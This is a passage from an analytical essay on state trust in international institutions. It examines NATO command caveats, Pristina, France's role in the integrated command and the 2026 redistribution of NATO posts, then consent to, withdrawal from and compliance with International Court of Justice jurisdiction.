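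Drawing on more than 250 interviews with senior officials in many countries, David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman found in *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014) that the restrictions depended a good deal on the type of government at home, so they were not necessarily a sign of distrust. Coalition governments, such as those of Germany and the Netherlands, faced different constraints from presidential systems like the American one or single-party governments like the British one of the time. *Comparing Caveats*, their article on the years 2003 to 2009, reports that troops from coalition governments were likely to have caveats, while those from presidential and single-party governments had fewer on average. It also reports that the particular restrictions depended on the decision-makers' backgrounds.

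A likely reason is that a coalition government needs the agreement of its most reluctant party. If that party will support a deployment only in a quiet province, the prime minister may have to choose between accepting a caveat and sending no troops. Randall reports that some NATO officers defend caveats for the same reason, since some countries could not take part without them.

The pattern has other possible causes. Germany has coalition governments, but its history also makes many voters wary of sending soldiers abroad, and a comparison of countries in a single war cannot easily separate the two effects. Interviews help, because officials can say what worried them, though they may give a respectable reason instead of the real one. An earlier paper from 2009, also titled *NATO at War*, examined two simpler explanations, rising casualties and a government's falling popularity, and rejected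 both. Neither was associated with tighter restrictions, and sometimes restrictions loosened instead, as they did in Canada.

A caveat does not necessarily show that a government distrusts foreign generals, and the best evidence for this also comes from Canada. When the Canadian general Rick Hillier took command of ISAF, Canada gave him little influence over its own contingent. According to Vanguard, a Canadian defence magazine, a Canadian colonel led those troops under fairly strict caveats, and Hillier had to call Ottawa if he wanted to override the colonel. Hillier later called such contingents "CAN'T BATs", a play on CANBAT, NATO's abbreviation for a Canadian battalion. The Canadian government can hardly have doubted the loyalty of a general it had promoted. It may have doubted the mission or wanted to make the decisions itself.

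### Pristina airfield

Caveats limit orders in advance, but in June 1999 a British officer, Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, refused an order after receiving it, and his government supported him. NATO had just ended its air campaign against Yugoslavia, and Jackson was leading its troops into Kosovo. About 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia and reached the airfield at Pristina first. The supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, feared that Russia would fly in reinforcements and establish its own sector of Kosovo, so he ordered Jackson to block the runways.

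Jackson replied that he was not going to start a third world war for Clark. He thought the Russians were isolated and that confronting them was more dangerous than their presence. The head of Britain's armed forces, Charles Guthrie, backed him, and Washington did not insist. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let Russian aircraft through their airspace, so the Russian reinforcements did not arrive. Russia later agreed to serve in the Kosovo force without a sector of its own.

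Clark could argue that a chain of command is useless if a subordinate may challenge its riskiest decisions. A force that waits for every government to agree will often act too late. But the British government would have failed its citizens if it had let its soldiers be drawn into a clash with a nuclear power on an order it thought reckless. The peaceful outcome does not show who was right, because neither general could have known that the neighbouring countries would keep their airspace closed to Russian reinforcements.

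Britain evidently did not trust the supreme commander enough to follow him into a fight with Russia. Its trust did not collapse, though, and it left its troops in the Kosovo force. Jackson did not suffer for his refusal and later became head of the British Army.

### France inside and outside the integrated command

In March 1966 French President Charles de Gaulle told US President Lyndon Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated commands and stop placing forces at the alliance's disposal. He wanted full sovereignty over French territory, where allied troops and headquarters were stationed, and he feared that integration could pull France into an American war. The supreme commander's headquarters moved from outside Paris to Belgium the following year.

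De Gaulle kept France in the North Atlantic Treaty, so France still promised to help an ally under attack. In 1967, French and NATO commanders worked out how their forces might fight together in Germany. A state could evidently want the alliance without wanting to hand over command in advance. Greece also left NATO's military command but stayed in the alliance in 1974, after Turkey invaded Cyprus, and rejoined the command in 1980.

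After the Cold War, France placed troops under NATO command in Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan while outside the integrated command structure. President Nicolas Sarkozy brought France back into the structure in 2009. He argued that France was risking soldiers' lives in operations that other countries' officers had planned, and that it should have its share of senior posts. France still stayed out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, kept sole control of its nuclear weapons and put no forces permanently under NATO command in peacetime.

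Sarkozy argued for the return more on grounds of influence than trust. The Socialists had voted against it, but when François Hollande became president in 2012, he asked Hubert Védrine, a former foreign minister, to review it. Védrine advised against leaving again, and France stayed. The Socialists' decision to keep the arrangement is better evidence of trust than Sarkozy's argument, although leaving again would also have meant losing France's posts and puzzling its allies.

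### European commanders under an American supreme commander

On 6 February 2026 the allies agreed to redistribute NATO's senior posts. According to NATO, Britain would take over Joint Force Command Norfolk and Italy would take over Naples, both from the United States, while Germany and Poland would take turns leading Brunssum. Europeans would then lead all three joint force commands. The United States would keep the post of supreme commander and add the maritime command to the land and air commands it already led, giving it all three component commands. The changes would follow the normal rotation of officers over several years.

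The first handover in the rotation from American to European commanders came on 24 September, when General Nick Perry succeeded an American admiral at Norfolk and became the first British officer to command there (NATO, 2026). The same day, the supreme commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, said that NATO could still count on Washington for vital military capabilities, though on a smaller scale than before (Siebold, 2026).

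The United States may also give up NATO's command for aid to Ukraine. Lieutenant General Guillaume Beaurpere, an American, took over the command on 3 August (NATO 2026). Two days earlier, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) had relayed a Politico report that Washington intended to give up leadership of the group coordinating military aid to Ukraine from Germany, over a transition of up to a year.

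These changes affect who gives the orders, but not how much authority a government transfers. The hypothetical battalion would still arrive under operational control, with the same caveat and the same red-card holder, whether the joint force commander was American or Italian. Under the agreement, American troops assigned to a joint force command will serve under a European more often. This is a concession by the United States, though a smaller one because an American still holds the top command.

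A few weeks before the agreement, Ruiz Palmer and Simón (2026) recommended in *Rebalancing NATO's Command* that Europeans take over the joint force commands gradually, as their own forces grew stronger. They warned that giving Europeans posts faster than they gained the means to fill them could hollow out the command structure. They also suggested that Europeans might begin to take over component commands after 2030, but the allies gave the United States the one component command it did not already lead. ICDS asks whether the European-led headquarters will have the staff, authority and access to capabilities they need for their new responsibilities.

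### Shared intelligence and Greenland

One uncertain point is how much access to intelligence allies hand over. NATO collects little intelligence of its own and relies on what members choose to share. The state that produces a secret report normally controls who else may see it, so a general can have operational control of an ally's brigade without being allowed to read everything the ally knows about the enemy facing that brigade. Ruiz Palmer and Simón list intelligence and surveillance among the capabilities for which NATO depends disproportionately on the United States.

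That dependence gives the supplier power. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which is not a member of NATO, for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. Later that year the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said that they had become more selective about what they told the Americans. Sharing has also grown where allies face the same danger. Siebold reports that NATO was increasing intelligence sharing in September 2026 after a wave of sabotage apparently linked to Russia.

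The dispute over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, further strained relations between the allies. President Donald Trump wanted the United States to acquire the island and for a long time would not rule out force. In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service wrote in its annual assessment that the United States no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had supported Denmark. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on a NATO member would end the alliance. Later that month Trump said he would not use force, and he dropped the tariff threat after meeting NATO's secretary general.

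Barely two weeks later, Denmark and the other allies agreed to keep an American as supreme commander. A Danish minister might well trust the general and distrust the president, but the general answers to the president as well as to NATO. As Ruiz Palmer and Simón explain, since 1952 the supreme commander has also commanded American forces in Europe. His professional good faith would protect Denmark only as far as his orders from Washington allowed.

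### How much trust the transfers show

Governments give NATO wide discretion over how to carry out an operation but little over its purpose. The Council decides why a force is deployed and roughly what it may do, and each government decides where its own troops may serve and for how long. Commanders choose the route, the timing and the units. This discretion is more than clerical, because a poor choice can be fatal.

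Putting forces under NATO command carries a greater risk of harm than almost any other form of state consent. In peacekeeping, the risk falls mainly on the soldiers, who had little part in the decision, and only indirectly on the ministers who sent them. The risk is much wider when the alliance defends its own territory. A small country on Russia's border that puts its only modern brigade under a joint force commander lets the commander decide whether to defend its capital or its neighbour's first.

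An ally's formal safeguards are a veto in the Council, caveats, red cards and the power to recall its troops. They work best when events are slow, and a government has to rely more on the commander's judgment as the fighting gets faster. A red-card holder can stop an air strike that planners have discussed all afternoon but can do nothing about an ambush that is already under way. Recalling a brigade in the middle of an invasion might lose the war.

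The hardest sign of legitimacy to find in NATO is a member enduring a decision it dislikes, because the safeguards prevent most such decisions. A government that dislikes a plan can block it or keep its own soldiers out. Britain continued to serve after Pristina, but we can infer little from this about how it would have behaved if Jackson had obeyed and British soldiers had died. Denmark's patience in 2026 followed a threat from another member rather than an order from NATO.

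The signs could reflect a limited trust in commanders' competence and professional honesty. They could also come from governments that trusted nobody but feared Russia, needed the United States or had never seriously considered another arrangement.

### Threat, American power and habit

Fear of a common enemy affects how much control allies hand over. If staying outside the alliance makes invasion more likely, a government may accept a commander it has little confidence in, just as the threat of sanctions could push a state into joining an inspectorate it distrusted. ICDS reports that defence spending by European Union countries has risen by more than 70 per cent since 2021, and allies have made many more forces available to NATO. In Afghanistan, where most members faced no direct threat to their territory, governments kept tighter control over their troops.

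But a shared threat cannot explain why states choose an integrated command over a looser alliance, because they could also fight together by coordinating their own commanders instead of obeying a common one. France faced the same Soviet threat as West Germany but spent the second half of the Cold War outside NATO's integrated command. Geography may account for part of the difference, since West Germany was on the front line and France was behind it.

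American power explains more about who holds the top post. European members need American intelligence, air defence, transport and long-range weapons, and the supreme commander's role is tied to American control of nuclear weapons. The United States would probably not put its nuclear forces in Europe under a European commander. If dependence alone explained the arrangement, European governments should take back authority as their own forces improve and American support shrinks. The new joint force commanders fit this pattern. The decision to give the United States a third component command fits it less well, though it may have been necessary to keep the Americans committed as they handed over other posts.

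Habit plausibly explains some of the structure's permanence. The supreme commander's authority still derives in part from a 1954 conference in London. Generations of officers have learned the same definitions and taken the same courses, and inventing a new system would be troublesome. But governments transfer troops deliberately, negotiating the terms of each deployment. In Randall's time, NATO compiled their caveats in a classified report twice a year. Habit may also be how trust develops, since an officer who has worked with allied staffs for twenty years has had many chances to judge their competence.

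These three explanations fit French service in Bosnia least well. When French soldiers joined the NATO force there in December 1995, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and France had spent almost thirty years outside the integrated command and had an established policy of independence from American leadership. It could have limited itself to aid and diplomacy. It had practical reasons to join, since French peacekeepers had already died in Bosnia under a weaker United Nations mission and only NATO could run such a large operation. But to act on those reasons, France had to judge that NATO's commanders would use its troops competently and honestly. Coming from a government that had insisted on keeping its soldiers under its own command, that judgment looks much like trust, though it covered only one operation, whose plan France had helped to approve.

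## Consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice

France had helped approve the plan for Bosnia and could bring its soldiers home. A state that accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance has no plan to approve, and it cannot call off a case that another state has brought against it. Formally, this gives the judges more discretion than most governments give a NATO general. But the Court cannot enforce its judgments, and governments have found many ways to limit the authority they give it.

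### Four routes to the Court

All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the Court's Statute, but this alone does not allow one member to sue another. The state being sued, called the respondent, must also have consented to the Court's jurisdiction, which it can do in four ways.

Under a special agreement, two states already in a dispute submit an agreed question to the Court. Gabon and Equatorial Guinea did this over their maritime boundary and three small islands, and in May 2025 the Court found that Equatorial Guinea held title to the islands. *Compromissory Clauses and the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* observes that few disputes reach the Court with the current agreement of all the parties. In the rest, the applicant has to rely on consent the respondent gave earlier.

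States often consent to the Court's jurisdiction in advance, through a clause in a treaty on another subject. The Court has jurisdiction over disputes about more than 300 treaties, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What is the International Court of Justice?* Gambia relied on one such clause, Article 9 of the Genocide Convention, to bring its case against Myanmar.

The optional clause is much wider. If a state accepts it without reservations, any other state that has also accepted it can sue that state over any question of international law. In practice, however, treaty clauses have played the greater role, as Vermeer and Akande (2019) explain in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*.

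A state can also consent after another state has filed a case against it, which lawyers call *forum prorogatum*. Under Article 38(5) of the Court's Rules, the Court sends the application to the respondent and does nothing more unless the respondent consents. According to the International Court of Justice, France was the first state to consent under this rule, in April 2003, to a case that the Republic of the Congo had filed four months earlier. Mali sought Algeria's consent under the same rule in September 2025, in an application accusing Algeria of destroying one of its drones. The NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025) reported that the Court had sent the application to Algeria but had not entered it on its list of cases.

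Romano (2007), in *Elements for a Theory of Consent*, calls consent to international adjudication both an expression of sovereignty and a cession of it. A state cedes little when, like France, it agrees to a single case after reading the papers. It cedes much more when it accepts the optional clause, because it does not know who its opponents in future cases will be or what the disputes will concern.

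### Reservations and Norwegian Loans

Optional-clause declarations create a "series of bilateral engagements", a phrase quoted in *Between Consent and Coherence*. The 75 declarations produce 2,775 possible pairs of states, and the Court's jurisdiction can differ from pair to pair because of reservations and reciprocity. If one state excludes fishing disputes and another excludes border disputes, neither can sue the other over fishing or borders, because each may rely on the other's reservation as if it were its own.

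In *Certain Norwegian Loans*, France sued Norway in 1955 under the optional clause. The dispute concerned bonds that Norway and two of its state banks had sold abroad between 1885 and 1909, many of them to French investors. France argued that the bonds were repayable in gold, but Norway was paying in banknotes that had lost value against gold.

Norway relied on a reservation in France's declaration because its own contained none that would have helped. The French reservation excluded matters that were essentially within national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway argued that reciprocity allowed it to exclude whatever it understood to be a domestic matter, and that its bonds were governed by Norwegian law. In 1957 the Court agreed by twelve votes to three that it had no jurisdiction, so a reservation France had written to protect itself from other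 states prevented French bondholders' claims from being heard.

Judge Hersch Lauterpacht agreed with the result but thought the French declaration was void. In his view, a state that decides for itself which disputes it has submitted has not accepted any obligation. The majority avoided this issue because neither party had raised it. The argument also bears on trust, since a respondent with such a reservation can end a case whenever it expects to lose. France dropped the reservation in 1959. The United States kept a similar one, known as the Connally reservation, for as long as it accepted the optional clause.

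States sometimes add a reservation when they expect a particular lawsuit. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its fishery measures in part of the north-west Atlantic, and ten months later it seized a Spanish trawler there. Spain sued, and the Court found that the reservation covered the seizure. Australia excluded disputes over maritime boundaries in March 2002, two months before its neighbour East Timor became independent.

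Other reservations protect states from surprise lawsuits. Cameroon accepted the optional clause on 3 March 1994 and sued Nigeria on 29 March, before the UN had told Nigeria about the declaration. Nigeria objected, but the Court held that a declaration takes effect as soon as a state deposits it. A state can prevent this by excluding cases brought by any state that accepted the clause less than twelve months before suing, as Australia, Bulgaria and Cyprus do.

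### Who decides whether a state has consented

Article 36(6) of the Statute, reprinted in Tomuschat's commentary *Article 36* (2019), provides that the Court settles disputes about its own jurisdiction. If the parties had this power instead, a respondent could escape its earlier consent by denying that it gave it, and an applicant could proceed without the respondent's consent. A third party therefore has to decide, and giving the decision to a second court would raise the same problem about that court's jurisdiction.

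The Court's judges may be tempted to interpret their powers broadly, and no higher court can correct them. But they have a reason for restraint, because states that think the Court has overreached can withdraw their consent to its jurisdiction over future cases. The Court has also declined jurisdiction in cases brought by Spain and France.

In *Controlling Consent* (2023), Christian Tams argues that once a state has consented to the Court's jurisdiction, control passes from the state to the Court. A respondent state has no representative in the judges' deliberations who can block a decision, as a NATO red-card holder can block the use of their own country's forces. Tams adds that courts' interpretations of the law influence later disputes, so a judgment may also affect states that were not parties to the case.

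Myanmar tried to stop Gambia's case by arguing, among other things, that Gambia was acting for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which cannot bring cases before the Court. The judges rejected this argument in July 2022, and the case went on to the judgment of November 2026.

Venezuela's dispute with Guyana shows how indirect consent can be. Guyana governs the oil-rich Essequibo region under an arbitral award of 1899, which Venezuela considers void. In 1966 the two sides signed the Geneva Agreement, which let the UN Secretary-General choose a method of settlement if they could not agree on one. In 2018 António Guterres chose the Court, and in 2020 the judges held, by twelve votes to four, that Venezuela had consented to this by signing the agreement. Venezuela still disagrees, although it argued for its territorial claim at the Court in May 2026 (World Oil, 2026, *Offshore oil dispute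 drives Venezuela-Guyana case at International Court*). In September its foreign minister, Félix Plasencia, denied the Court's jurisdiction while defending the Geneva Agreement (Guárate, 2026, *Venezuela no acatará ninguna decisión de la CIJ sobre la Guayana Esequiba*). In November, when the judges had yet to rule, its acting president again refused to accept the Court's role, according to *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (Silva, 2026).

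Even if the judges read the agreement correctly, the agreement is poor evidence that Venezuela ever trusted them. At most, Venezuela trusted the Secretary-General to choose well. Guyana's attitude is hard to read too. Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reports that President Irfaan Ali is confident the Court will rule in Guyana's favour, but this does not show whether Guyana would accept a ruling against it.

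### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and helped mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued on 9 April 1984, relying on both countries' optional-clause declarations (International Court of Justice, 1984).

The United States expected the case, and three days before Nicaragua filed it, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that the American declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But the United States had promised in the declaration, which dated from 1946, to give six months' notice before terminating it. American lawyers argued that, under the principle of reciprocity, the United States could end its declaration at once because Nicaragua could do the same. The Court held that reciprocity applies to the scope and substance of what states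 accept, including their reservations, but not to the notice they must give before withdrawing.

The United States had a better argument about Nicaragua's own consent. Nicaragua had made its declaration in 1929, for the Court's predecessor, but the papers needed to complete its acceptance never reached Geneva. The judges still decided by eleven votes to five that the declaration was valid, partly because official lists had included Nicaragua for decades without objection. They found a second basis for jurisdiction in a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. Overall, they voted fifteen to one that the Court had jurisdiction, with the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissenting.

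In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the proceedings in Nicaragua's case against it, calling them a misuse of the Court for political purposes. In October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the optional clause altogether. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, told the Senate that most states had never accepted the clause and that the United States had never used it successfully against another state. These complaints were reasonable, but they had been just as true a few years earlier, when the United States was willing to remain bound by the clause.

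Withdrawal does not end a pending case. In June 1986 the Court found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and owed it reparation. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins at the Court can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States vetoed the resolutions calling for compliance and never paid. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after Nicaraguans had elected a government friendlier to the United States.

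### Other withdrawals

In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France said that its declaration under the optional clause excluded matters of national defence, refused to appear, and went on testing despite an interim order from the Court. It withdrew the declaration in January 1974. That December, the judges dismissed the cases as having no remaining purpose, because French leaders had publicly promised to stop atmospheric tests. France kept that promise, though it moved its tests underground and never restored its declaration.

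In 2005 the United States withdrew from the optional protocol that sends disputes about the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to the Court, after losing cases brought under it. The convention requires the police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. The United States had proposed the protocol and was the first to use it, against Iran during the hostage crisis of 1979. Paraguay, Germany and Mexico each later used it against the United States on behalf of nationals on death row. In March 2004 the Court found violations in the cases of 51 Mexicans and ordered the United States to review their convictions and sentences.

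President George W. Bush told state courts in February 2005 to carry out the review. A week later his government withdrew from the protocol. It thus tried to comply with one judgment while preventing more like it, much as Japan later did over whaling. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that Bush had no power to give state courts such an order, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

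Colombia ended its acceptance of the optional clause in December 2001, the day before Nicaragua sued it over islands and waters in the Caribbean. In its letter, which appears in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, Colombia promised a new declaration in due course, but it has not made one. Kenya withdrew its acceptance in September 2021, less than three weeks before the Court ruled on its maritime boundary with Somalia. The UN list shows fourteen states whose declarations are no longer in force, some because they expired rather than because the state withdrew them.

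### Declarations and disputes in 2025 and 2026

Iceland accepted the optional clause on 26 February 2026, bringing the total to 75 states (Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*), or 39 per cent of UN members. In 1997 no more than 60 of the 185 members, or 32 per cent, had accepted it, according to a judicial opinion in the database of CEJIL, a human rights organisation. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has a declaration in force.

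The total does not reflect changes in what states accept. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, Iran made a declaration on 26 June 2023 that covered only disputes about the immunity of states and their property. The next day it sued Canada over state immunity. Two months later Canada replaced its own declaration with one that excludes applicants that accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction less than twelve months before suing, and requires six months' notice of any claim. A Polish declaration that took effect in January 2025 requires similar notice and also excludes disputes over borders, the environment and foreign debts.

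Treaty clauses also lead to disputes over jurisdiction. In March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates under the Genocide Convention, accusing it of arming a militia that was killing the Masalit people in Darfur. The Emirates had ratified the convention with a reservation to Article 9, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes between parties. In May the Court refused Sudan's request for an interim order and, by nine votes to seven, removed the case from its list. Had Myanmar made the same reservation in 1956, the Court could not have heard Gambia's genocide case against it.

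In a case before the Court, Nicaragua accuses Germany of "facilitating genocide" in Gaza by supporting Israel. On 7 September 2026 Germany's representative, Julia Monar, told the judges that they lacked jurisdiction (AFP, *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026). Germany accepts the optional clause, and respondents raise whatever defences they have, so its objection does not show that it rejects the Court. Tams argued for Germany at an earlier stage of this case.

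### How often states comply

Studies of compliance with the Court's judgments disagree, mainly because they define compliance differently. Constanze Schulte's *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) traced individual decisions through the diplomatic record to see whether the parties eventually did what the Court required. It found a good record for final judgments and a much poorer one for interim orders. Colter Paulson's *Compliance with Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice since 1987* (2004) found nothing as openly defiant as the American response to the Nicaragua judgment, though some losing states had been slow or grudging. Aloysius Llamzon's *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007) covered much the same period and concluded that almost all the judgments had met with substantial, if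 imperfect, compliance.

Scholars who classify each case as either complied with or not report lower compliance rates. *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, 2004) puts the rate at about two-thirds. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Eric Posner and John Yoo, 2005) reports roughly 86 per cent for cases under special agreements but only about 40 per cent for cases under the optional clause, with cases under treaty clauses in between. The Court had decided only a few dozen such cases by then, so reclassifying two or three of them would change these percentages a good deal.

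Eight well-known judgments, chosen for contrast and not as a sample, show how much depends on the definition.

| Case and year of judgment | Route | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Canada/United States, 1984 | Special agreement | Both accepted the maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine |
| Libya/Chad, 1994 | Special agreement | Libya withdrew from the disputed strip within four months |
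| Hungary/Slovakia, 1997 | Special agreement | The two never agreed on how to carry out the ruling on their Danube dams |
| Nicaragua v. United States, 1986 | Optional clause and treaty | The United States paid nothing |
| Cameroon v. Nigeria, 2002 | Optional clause | Nigeria objected, then completed its handover of the Bakassi peninsula in 2008 |
| Australia v. Japan, 2014 | Optional clause | Japan revoked its whaling permits, then began a new programme |
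| Mexico v. United States, 2004 | Treaty clause | Some prisoners got relief, but Texas carried out executions |
| Nicaragua v. Colombia, 2012 | Treaty clause | Colombia rejected the ruling, and in 2022 the Court found that it had violated Nicaragua's rights |

Three of the eight losing or affected states, those in the Gulf of Maine, Libya/Chad and whaling cases, promptly did what the judgment literally ordered. If delayed compliance also counts, Nigeria brings the total to four. If partial compliance counts too, the Mexican case brings it to five. Anyone who thinks Japan evaded the whaling judgment would subtract one from each total.

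Matei Alexianu (2023), in *Provisional, But Not (Always) Pointless*, found that states complied with about half of the court's interim orders, which roughly fits Schulte's finding. This rate is weak evidence of how often states comply with final judgments, because interim orders often require a government to stop fighting in the middle of a war.

The record on Myanmar is only weeks old. Nu, Van Schaack and Hart (2026), in *Justice Has Prevailed in the ICJ Myanmar Case. What Happens Now?*, call the ruling a starting point. That is sensible, because Nigeria would have counted as defiant if someone had judged its response in the first month.

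### Whether choosing the Court improves compliance

Posner and Yoo's figures suggest that a state complies more readily when both parties chose the Court for the dispute at hand. A plausible reason is that a government that signs a special agreement has already told its parliament and voters that judges will decide. If it loses, it can't easily complain that its opponent forced it into court, and it has only recently promised to accept the ruling. A government sued under a clause that its predecessors signed forty years earlier has made no such preparations.

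But governments choose which disputes to send to the court. They are likely to pick ones they can accept losing, such as a dispute over a maritime boundary where both sides want to start drilling and care more about having a settled line than about where it runs. Ginsburg and McAdams argue that courts can secure compliance without force in this kind of dispute, because a ruling gives both sides an obvious point to coordinate on. This selection effect could produce a large gap in compliance even if the route to the court made no difference.

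Suppose that states comply with 90 per cent of rulings in easy disputes and 40 per cent in hard ones, whether the case reached the Court by special agreement or under the optional clause. If 80 of 100 special-agreement disputes are easy, states will comply with 80 of the rulings. If only 20 of 100 optional-clause disputes are easy, they will comply with 50. The gap is 30 points, even though the route to the Court had no effect on compliance. Posner and Yoo report a larger gap of about 46 points. At these compliance rates, the mix of disputes could explain all of that gap only if nearly every special-agreement dispute were easy and nearly every optional-clause dispute were hard.

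How a case reaches the Court does not reliably show how serious the dispute is or whether it will be resolved. Libya and Chad agreed to go to the Court over the Aouzou Strip even though they had fought over it, and Libyan troops were occupying it when the Court awarded it to Chad. Hungary and Slovakia also chose the Court but still failed to settle their dispute. Nigeria gave up territory in a region with oil to Cameroon, though it had never agreed to face Cameroon in that case.

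Libya and Nigeria faced more similar levels of difficulty, since both had to withdraw soldiers from land they claimed. Libya took four months and Nigeria almost six years, which is consistent with some benefit from choosing the Court. But Libya also had reason to look cooperative because it was under UN sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing, while Nigeria had to leave Bakassi, where most inhabitants considered themselves Nigerian. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, spent years mediating between Nigeria and Cameroon.

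Two cases involving the United States allow an even closer comparison, because they concern the same state in the same period. The United States accepted the Gulf of Maine ruling in October 1984 and withdrew from the Nicaragua case three months later. It had chosen to take only the first dispute to the Court, and it and Canada had a say in which five judges would hear it. But fishing grounds shared with an ally mattered less to the United States than the Cold War in Central America. Much of the gap in compliance probably arises because the disputes that states choose to submit are easier, and the studies cannot show how much of the rest is due to the choice itself.

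### What accepting jurisdiction shows about trust

Diplomats often treat use of the Court as evidence of trust. One delegate said in a United Nations meeting that the number and variety of cases attested to the trust member states place in the Court. Guterres drew a similar conclusion in April 2026 from a docket busier than ever before (Radio Algérie's *Guterres Emphasizes the Mandatory Respect for the Rulings of the International Court*, 2026). This inference is doubtful because a lawsuit needs only one willing state. The docket includes cases like Sudan's, where the applicant hopes for help and the respondent does not want to be in court. An increase in the number of states accepting jurisdiction over themselves would be better evidence of trust.

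Judges have much more discretion under a broad optional-clause declaration, which they have the power to interpret, than under a special agreement. France's conduct suggests that this difference matters to governments. It has stayed out of the optional clause since 1974, but it agreed in 2003 to answer a case from the Congo and in 2006 to answer one from Djibouti, both of which it could have refused. It seems to object less to the judges than to accepting their jurisdiction before it knows what they will be asked to decide.

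A state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction also risks real harm, since it can lose territory, fishing grounds or large sums of money. But a losing government can usually still refuse to comply, unlike a soldier under a reckless general. A powerful state that expects to defy any serious loss risks little more than embarrassment. Nigeria and Libya held the disputed land when the Court ruled against them, so much of their exposure came from their own decision to leave it.

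Safeguards vary more than the count of 75 suggests. Costa Rica's declaration has no reservations beyond reciprocity and renews automatically every five years. Iran's covers only one subject. Iceland's is broad but has limits on the law of the sea, and Iceland can withdraw it by giving notice. Britain presents its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction as proof of its support for the Court (Langrish, in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*). Yet in 2017 it excluded most nuclear disarmament claims from its declaration, even though it had won the case the Marshall Islands brought against it on that subject. A twelve-month rule may reflect distrust of opportunistic neighbours rather than of the judges, but that explanation fits less well when a state excludes a subject on which it has just been sued.

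France, the United States, Colombia and Kenya all left the optional clause when judges had begun, or were about to begin, examining something they cared about. Their earlier consent apparently depended on not losing much. Japan and Britain stayed but excluded the sensitive subject from the Court's jurisdiction, which is consistent with trusting the Court on some matters but not others.

Norway has the best record of continuing to accept jurisdiction after a serious loss. In 1931 it claimed part of eastern Greenland, and Denmark sued under the optional clause of the ICJ's predecessor. Norway lost in April 1933 and revoked its claim two days later. Its acceptance of the clause ran for ten years at a time, and in 1936 it renewed when it could have let the acceptance lapse. Britain, France and Denmark have each sued it since, and Norway still accepts the clause.

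Self-interest partly explains this, since Norway is a small country with a long coast and stronger neighbours, and it has more to gain from courts than from contests of strength. Many Norwegians had also cared little about Greenland. But a government that valued the clause only as a way to win cases had good reason to reconsider after losing in 1933. Norway renewed its acceptance three years later, which is hard to explain unless its officials thought the judges had treated their country fairly.

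## Whether consent and perceived legitimacy increase compliance

Norway gave up its claim to eastern Greenland two days after losing the case. If its officials did so because they thought the judges had a right to decide, their belief in the Court's legitimacy changed what Norway did. Pellet thinks consent generally encourages this kind of compliance. In his view, a state is still bound by an obligation it no longer wants to carry out, and neither its will nor its consent explains why. But according to Besson's summary of his chapter, consent supports the obligation's legitimacy and makes it more acceptable, so states carry it out more effectively.

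Pellet's claim could fail in two ways. Officials may not see a treaty as legitimate if an earlier government signed it under pressure. Or they may think a ruling is legitimate but ignore it because they would lose an election if they obeyed it. A good record of compliance with ratified treaties does not rule out either failure, since states may comply for reasons unrelated to consent or legitimacy.

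### Three motives for obeying

Suppose international inspectors tell a government to close a dangerous chemical plant, and it does. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd distinguishes three motives it might have. The government may fear punishment, which Hurd calls coercion. It may act from self-interest, perhaps because its neighbours buy more from a country with safe factories. Or it may believe that it ought to obey the inspectors, which Hurd calls legitimacy. This is perceived legitimacy, since it depends only on the government's belief and not on whether the inspectors deserve obedience.

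The motives should lead to different conduct when circumstances change. Hurd expects a system based on coercion to spend heavily on surveillance and to get little compliance when nobody is watching. A self-interested government needs no watching while it benefits from complying, but it will reopen the plant once the lost production costs more than the extra trade is worth. A government that believes in the inspectors' authority should keep the plant closed longer than fear or profit would explain, though it might reopen it if the losses grew large enough.

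Belief in legitimacy is hard to separate from self-interest as a motive for compliance. Hurd thinks that this belief changes how a state sees its own interests, so a minister who sincerely says that obeying inspectors is good for the country may be describing either motive. Researchers cannot observe motives directly, so Hurd relies on indirect evidence. His main case is the norm against intervening in other sovereign states. Governments mostly take this norm for granted, which he thinks fits badly with the idea that they obey it from fear or calculation. But most governments could not profitably invade a neighbour, so they may lose nothing by taking the norm for granted. Better evidence would come from governments that obey the norm when they could gain by breaking it.

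Hurd points out that strong convictions about what is legitimate can also lead people to break laws that conflict with those convictions. For example, a health minister who believes deeply in a treaty's purpose might defy the committee that interprets the treaty.

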